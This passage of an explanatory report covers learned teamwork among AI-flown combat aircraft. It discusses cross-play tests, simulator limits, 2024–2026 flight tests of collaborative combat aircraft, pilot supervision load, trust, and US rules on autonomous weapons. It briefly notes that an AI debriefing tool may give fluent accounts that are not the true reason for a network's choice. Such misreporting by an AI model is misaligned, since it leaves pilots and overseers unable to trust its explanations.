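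Suppose the original pairs win 80% and 76% of their fights, and the mixed pairs win 62% and 66%. The averages are 78% and 64%, so $C$ is 14 points. Each lead and each wingman appears once in the original pairs and once in the mixed pairs, so differences in individual skill largely cancel out. With 1,000 fights per combination, the margin of error is about ±3 points. A result near zero would be ambiguous, because the aircraft might not coordinate at all, or both runs might have learned the same sensible conventions.

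Dantas and colleagues already have most of what such a test needs. In one version of their task, a learned lead flies with a wingman that follows expert rules, and in the other, both aircraft share a learned policy. They trained a separate policy for each version. Pairing the lead from the second version with the rule-based wingman would show how much that lead depends on its usual partner.

Cutting off information about the partner tests a different part of coordination. In B-ACE, each aircraft receives nine quantities about its ally, including position, heading and remaining missiles. A researcher could blank these out while both aircraft keep flying. A drop in the win rate could mean that the team had been using the information, or only that the network handled an unfamiliar input badly. Substituting a partner's data from another fight would help separate the two explanations, because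 the values would look normal but be unrelated to the current fight. Toubman's dummy rules served a similar purpose. Retraining a team without the partner data would show whether it could manage without it.

Researchers can also replace one cooperative decision with a simple rule, as Selmonaj and colleagues did when they replaced the commander's choice of target with the nearest-opponent rule. Counting how often two aircraft attack the same enemy, or leave one enemy unwatched, would show where any difference in win rate comes from. BVR Sim normally picks the targets itself, so this test would need its lower-level commands, which let a program specify a target.

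None of these measures is enough alone. A team might lose many fights after a swap because its members rely on an arbitrary habit, such as always turning left together, rather than on good tactics. The swap test measures only how much the partners depend on each other, so the win rate is still needed to show whether this dependence is useful.

### Four limitations, and one missing from the list

Pierron and Lahire collected the limitations that researchers report in their own papers and sorted them into four groups:

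- Sensing is too simple. Several simulators reduce radar detection and lock-on to basic rules, or offer little variety in missiles.
- The teams are too alike. Many studies have equal numbers of identical aircraft on both sides, and many cover only close combat.
- Communication within the team is too reliable.
- Simulation is too slow. JSBSim runs on ordinary processors, so faster graphics cards speed up the learning but not the flying.

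BVR Sim makes progress on the second and fourth points, with mixed aircraft and a faster version. It makes less progress on the others. Sun and Tan describe their radar and missile data as simplified, and list communications, electronic warfare, terrain and weather among the parts that are still incomplete.

The list depends on what researchers say about their own work, so it can miss problems they do not mention. None of its four groups covers the small number of training runs or the choice of test opponents. Even a team with realistic radar and radios would be hard to evaluate if its win rate came from one run against one opponent.

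More realism can make this problem worse. If a better radar model halves the speed of the simulation, the same computing budget allows only half as many training runs. Pierron and Lahire recommend running simulations on graphics processors and using models with adjustable levels of detail. Greco's (2026) master's thesis on close combat takes a related approach, using simple environments to develop algorithms and a physics-based one to check them. The physics-based check is essential because agents can learn to depend on a simplification. Training in B-ACE, for example, gives an agent no incentive to save fuel.

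## AI-flown formations and human supervision

By late 2026, AI software had flown real jets in coordinated pairs. As far as public accounts show, no AI-flown team had yet fought a team of real aircraft.

Most of these flights were part of the development of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. The US Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). It wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

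### What has flown since 2024

| Test | Aircraft flown by AI | Opponents | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firejet target drones, 2024 | 2, cooperating | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gripen E with Helsing's agent, 2025 | 1 | A real Gripen D in one flight | Pilot aboard |
| Gripen E with Saab's own agents, about 2024 to 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| US Navy target drones, December 2025 | 2, cooperating | 2 simulated aircraft | Directions from a virtual F/A-18 |
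| VENOM F-16, June and July 2026 | 1 | None mentioned | Pilot aboard, able to switch the AI off |
| FQ-44 with an F-22, early October 2026 | 1 | Unclear | Directions from the F-22's pilot |
| Two FQ-44s, 26 October 2026 | 2, cooperating | Unclear | Probably an operator on the ground |

The Firejet flights used Hivemind, an AI pilot from the US company Shield AI. According to the company's announcement, carried by IMPO as *Shield AI Achieves Multi-Jet Aircraft Autonomy in Firejet Flight Test*, two agents communicated in the air and flew coordinated manoeuvres, with all the computing on board.

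The Swedish manufacturer Saab revealed in late 2026 that it had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E fighter for about two years, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Saab had also worked with the developer Helsing, whose agent Centaur first flew on a Gripen E on 28 May 2025 and took part in a series of BVR engagements. Saab announced in June 2025 that Centaur steered the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, and that one of the engagements was against a real Gripen D.

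Less is public about Saab's own agents. Saab says in a statement carried in Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* that an agent trained in simulation controlled the aircraft in BVR combat scenarios. The statement does not give the number of aircraft, the type of opponent or the supervisor's role. Saab develops reinforcement learning agents, language models and hybrids of the two, but does not say which flew. Peter Nilsson, who heads its advanced programs, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use, but Saab has an interest in selling them, and the statement contains no win rates or other results.

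NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) gives a fuller account of the US Navy's test on 11 December 2025. Two real BQM-177A target drones flew with Hivemind software while a computer added a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated adversaries. The F/A-18 acted as lead and ordered the drones to defend specific patrol areas. When the adversaries moved in, the drones responded as their task required. NAVAIR does not explain which responses the software had learned and which people had programmed. It also does not say whether a person controlled the virtual lead, although one contractor supplied a pilot's interface.

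### VENOM and Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

The VENOM program converts standard F-16s so that AI can fly them. DARPA reports that the conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. During tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, a pilot stayed in the cockpit to monitor the AI and could take back control with a switch.

The flights DARPA announced in July involved one AI-flown aircraft. The converted F-16s will next fly in the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which is to test several agents in flight and move on to BVR combat with more than one aircraft. DARPA did not say in its announcement how the agents learned, though the program's name suggests reinforcement learning. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as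 already routine, with BVR combat as the next step.

VENOM therefore follows the same order as the research. It has several aircraft, so it is better suited to learning about real teams than the single X-62A, but the July flights provide no evidence about teamwork yet.

### The October formation flight

*Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* (Cushman, 2025) reports that the prototype of the FQ-44 first flew in late October 2025. A year later, on 26 October 2026, two FQ-44s flew together with Hivemind. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) places the flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range and reports that the pair flew in formation and carried out coordinated BVR manoeuvres. An automatically generated summary of the article adds that an operator on the ground gave general instructions without guiding the aircraft continuously, but this detail is less certain than the rest because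 such summaries can contain errors.

Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, describes the flight as the first "multi-ship" formation of CCAs to use Hivemind. Hivemind had already coordinated pairs of jets, with the Firejets and the Navy's drones, so the advance was using aircraft built for the job. Much of the public account comes from the developer, Shield AI, which Comoglio (2026) credits as a source in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*.

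The descriptions do not make clear how much of the coordination the software had learned. Handwritten rules can keep aircraft in formation and trigger a manoeuvre when an enemy comes within a certain distance. Two aircraft can follow such rules against real opponents, simulated ones or none. To show learned cooperation, the developers would need to publish which decisions the policy made and how the same pair performed when fixed rules made those decisions instead.

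Another uncrewed jet, the XQ-67A, flew over the same Nevada range to test autonomous teaming, Singsit (2026) reported on 3 November in *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for a larger test, Emerald Flag, which was about to start in December. Trevithick and Altman report that the exercise would be the first in which CCAs joined a larger force of crewed fighters. Its results were not yet available on 3 December.

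### Why teams are harder to move from simulation to flight

An aircraft flown by AI must handle the differences between simulation and its real flight behavior. In a team, it must also handle its partners' errors, and the information it receives about them can arrive late or not at all.

Suppose a wingman receives the lead's position and speed by radio and assumes that the lead will continue in a straight line until the next message. If the lead turns with a sideways acceleration $a$, the wingman's estimate after $t$ seconds is wrong by about

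$$\text{error} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

In a hard turn of about 5 g, $a$ is roughly 50 metres per second squared. The error is 4 metres after 0.4 seconds, 25 metres after one second and 400 metres after four. A policy trained with instant messages has not been trained to correct for this error. It may turn towards where its partner no longer is, and the partner then reacts to that unexpected turn.

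Errors in the aircraft model spread in a similar way. Sun and Tan's policy never won when it flew an F-22 with the F-16's controller settings. In a team, an aircraft that turns more slowly than its simulated version also arrives late for its partner. A common remedy is domain randomization, in which each training fight uses slightly different values for drag, thrust, sensor errors and message delays. For teams, it makes sense to draw these values separately for each aircraft, because otherwise every aircraft trains with a partner that has the same faults.

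Running a simulation more times does not correct errors in its model. AIN reports that a new computing centre lets Saab run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older machines took to run it 1,200 times. This helps greatly when rewards are rare and when training runs need to be repeated. But if the simulated radio never fails, even a billion hours of simulation will give the AI no experience of a failed radio.

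Safety rules also change how a policy behaves. In simulation, a collision reduces the reward, while in a test flight the aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, usually with some means of enforcing it. If safety software overrides an aircraft that comes too close, its partner must respond to a movement that the policy did not choose and may never have produced in training. Researchers can reduce this problem by including the same safety software in the simulated fights, so that the team trains under the limits that apply in flight, though it may then fly more cautiously.

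The difficulty extends beyond learned tactics. Trevithick and Altman cite earlier reporting that preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft remained a challenge for the Marine Corps. They also describe strict federal limits on where uncrewed aircraft may fly, and assume that crewed planes escorted the four CCAs to Florida. Gaining real team experience therefore takes a great deal of preparation.

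The Navy's arrangement, which engineers call live, virtual and constructive testing, avoids part of this risk. The drones flew in real weather with real engines and radio links, while their opponents existed only in a computer and could not collide with anything. Such a test can show whether two aircraft stay coordinated in real flight. It is weaker evidence of whether they can detect an enemy, because the simulator holds the enemy's exact position. NAVAIR does not describe the sensor model, which determines how much the drones had to find out for themselves.

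### Unfamiliar partners in mixed formations

A CCA must cooperate with crewed fighters and possibly with uncrewed aircraft that use other software. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* briefing pairs General Atomics with the autonomy supplier Collins, part of RTX, and Anduril with Shield AI. The Air Force wants to be able to change suppliers, so it uses a common interface between aircraft and autonomy software. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that a YFQ-44A switched from one company's software to the other's during a flight in February 2026 and completed test tasks with both.

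Two programs with a common interface can exchange orders and positions but may still follow different conventions, for example about which aircraft takes which target. A formation of YFQ-42s and YFQ-44s could have this mismatch if each type flies with its original supplier's software. Cross-play tests could detect it.

Human partners add more variety. An agent trained only with copies of itself has never flown with someone who hesitates, changes a plan halfway through or forgets to announce a turn. Simulated human partners can fill some of this gap, but only if they make human mistakes. The pilots Källström and colleagues surveyed wanted artificial aircraft to behave predictably in basic training, and pilots in a real formation have similar reasons to want predictable partners.

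Flying near crewed aircraft is only a first step towards working with them. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on joint flights in September 2026, when trials of teaming had yet to begin. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A for the first time. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave the drone high-level directions. This was the easiest case, because one pilot controlled only one drone.

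### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Human supervision takes two main forms. A system with a person in the loop waits for approval before it acts, while one with a person on the loop acts unless the person intervenes. DARPA describes the VENOM tests as on the loop. Unlike someone supervising several distant aircraft, the pilot in these tests watches a single agent from inside the aircraft, feels every turn and needs no radio link to stop it.

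The Air Force has not clearly stated how many CCAs one person will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, cites proposals from three to eight per crewed fighter. Suppose that each drone needs ten seconds of attention at a time, and that flying leaves the pilot half of each minute for the drones. With $N$ drones, each then gets attention once every

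$$\frac{10N}{0.5} = 20N \text{ seconds}$$

Each drone would get a turn once a minute in a group of three and once every 160 seconds in a group of eight. In Sun and Tan's test case, a missile took at most 36 seconds to arrive, so a drone could fire or be shot down before its next turn. The ten-second figure is invented, but halving it would still leave each of eight drones unattended for more than a minute.

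Cooperation makes supervision harder than the number of aircraft suggests, because a supervisor often cannot judge one aircraft without knowing what the others are doing. In Liu and colleagues' replay, a supporter drew fire for its leader, but to someone watching only the supporter, it would look as if it had failed to react. Counting the pilot's own aircraft, a formation with three drones has six pairs of aircraft whose interactions might matter, and a formation with eight drones has 36.

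Trevithick reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in Air Force acquisition, said at a conference on 1 December 2026, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." Cropsey wants the pilot to face a fairly simple set of decisions even when the battle is complex.

Hierarchical policies can simplify these decisions by letting a person assign a task, such as defending an area, and leave the manoeuvres to the software. The Navy's drones and the F-22 test both used this kind of direction. A person could not approve each tactical command from a program like the 2D Swiss commander, which gives every aircraft a new one about once a second. The supervisor could instead watch the commands as a summary of what the team is doing, but Selmonaj and colleagues found that some aircraft ran away when their command was "attack". A useful display would need to show such contradictions.

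A supervisor who takes over one aircraft in a trained pair can disrupt the pair's cooperation, because the other aircraft then has an unfamiliar partner. If the supervisor turns the supporter away from danger, for example, the leader may continue an attack that only made sense while the supporter was drawing fire. Sending both aircraft home avoids this but gives up the mission. Developers could prepare a team for interruptions by having a simulated supervisor redirect aircraft at random times during training. They could then test how the win rate and the number of losses change when the supervisor intervenes.

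CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, favours having the mission leader control the drones when a mission needs quick adjustments, supported by fast links and software designed for a busy pilot. It favours a command centre when the aim is to concentrate many aircraft on one objective. A command centre can divide the work among several people, but it depends on longer links and creates a risk that a pilot and a distant operator will give the same drone conflicting orders.

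### Trust and how to measure it

Pilots who distrust a drone will be distracted by checking on it, and pilots who trust it too much may miss its mistakes. In 2021, DARPA reported on an experiment that measured distrust. Researchers in its ACE program put sensors in an L-29 training jet and tracked where pilots turned their heads and eyes while they managed a simulated battle and left the flying to someone or something else. The researchers treated time spent looking outside to check on the flying as a sign of low trust, so they were measuring behaviour instead of opinions. But the experiment only covered trust in how one aircraft was flown, and a CCA's supervisor must also decide whether to trust a team's tactics.

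Supervisors can also trust automation too much. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the crews had learned to trust the software. People were in a position to stop both shots. The comparison with AI-flown formations is limited because Patriot did not learn its tactics and its crews were defending against missiles, but the incidents show that human supervision does not by itself prevent errors.

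Good supervision requires trust that varies with the system's reliability in each situation. Researchers could measure this by mixing correct and faulty team decisions in a simulator and recording how often pilots stop each kind. A pilot who stops 90% of the faulty decisions and 5% of the correct ones is supervising well. A pilot who stops 40% of both may look careful because they intervene often, but they are doing no better than guessing at which decisions are faulty.

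The Air Force expects trust to come mainly from practice. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers simulations and exercises essential. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the unit preparing CCAs for service expects Emerald Flag to build trust and answer basic questions, such as whether the radio works. Practice helps only if pilots find out why the aircraft acted as they did. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a debriefing tool that lets pilots question a CCA's mission data as if its pilot were in the room. Such a tool may answer fluently without giving the true reason for a neural network's choice, so it also needs testing on cases where researchers know the cause.

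### Rules on the use of force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action. Most autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials.

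Because the wording covers groups of targets, a system can still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selects two enemy aircraft and the drones decide which of them engages each one. The drones could therefore use target allocation, one of the main skills that researchers train, on targets that a person has already selected.

Defensive support fits the semi-autonomous definition less easily. If a third enemy, which no person has selected, attacks one of the drones, a good free fighter would engage it at once. Under the definition, the partner has to wait for a person or limit its help to manoeuvring and warning. The conflict is sharper when communications fail, because the directive has, since its first version in 2012, forbidden a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft to select new targets in that situation. A team trained without this restriction may have learned tactics that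 it is not allowed to use, so the restriction belongs in the simulation.

The directive also calls for realistic tests against adversaries that adapt. Most published experiments, with their frozen opponents, would not meet that standard.

In tests so far, the Air Force has stressed that people keep control of weapons. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its account of the first live-fire test of a YFQ-44A, emphasises human oversight of the release and describes a purely digital target. The YFQ-42A followed with its own test, reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Each test involved a shot from one aircraft, so neither shows how a person would oversee several aircraft preparing to fire within seconds of each other.

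### Arguments for and against

Supporters of CCAs first cite numbers and risk. The Air Force briefing lists numerical superiority among the threats CCAs are meant to counter, and it describes them as aircraft that commanders can accept putting at risk. An uncrewed partner can also serve as bait without endangering a pilot. This changes how heavily a loss should count, a value that many training rewards now set arbitrarily.

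Lieutenant General Niemi told US senators that robot fighters would at some point be better than crewed ones, and that the United States should not be left without an answer, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*. Experts quoted in Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026) worry about fast and reckless enemy agents that operate with less oversight. This is a serious reason to study such opponents, but a weaker reason to reduce supervision of one's own aircraft, because a fast system that attacks the wrong aircraft does not help against them.

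Some of the doubts come from inside the Air Force. In 2024, Brigadier General Doug Wickert, who oversaw the development of AI piloting, called complete reliance on robotic warfare "centuries away" in Defense One's *Robot reality check*. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, preferred teams of people and machines to drones that choose their own targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. The flights of 2026 show rapid progress, but people still gave the directions, so the flights do not contradict either general. Niemi's prediction is also compatible with Wickert's, because a robot could win more dogfights than a pilot long before anyone could rely entirely on robots to fight a war.

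Critics outside the military object to delegating the decision to use force to software, however well the aircraft fly. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, places and duration, and supervision that allows timely intervention. Air combat is in some ways easier to justify automating than ground combat, because the intended targets are military aircraft and fewer civilians are nearby. But beyond visual range nobody can identify the target by eye, and airliners and friendly aircraft share the airspace.

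Learned teamwork adds to critics' concern that AI-flown aircraft are hard to predict. A developer can test one policy in many situations, but a team's behaviour also depends on which partners fly together, which of them survive and which messages arrive. Supporters can reply that human formations are unpredictable too, and that people make fatal mistakes under stress. Settling the question would require comparing human, mixed and AI-flown teams in the same scenarios, and counting attacks on wrong targets separately from wins.
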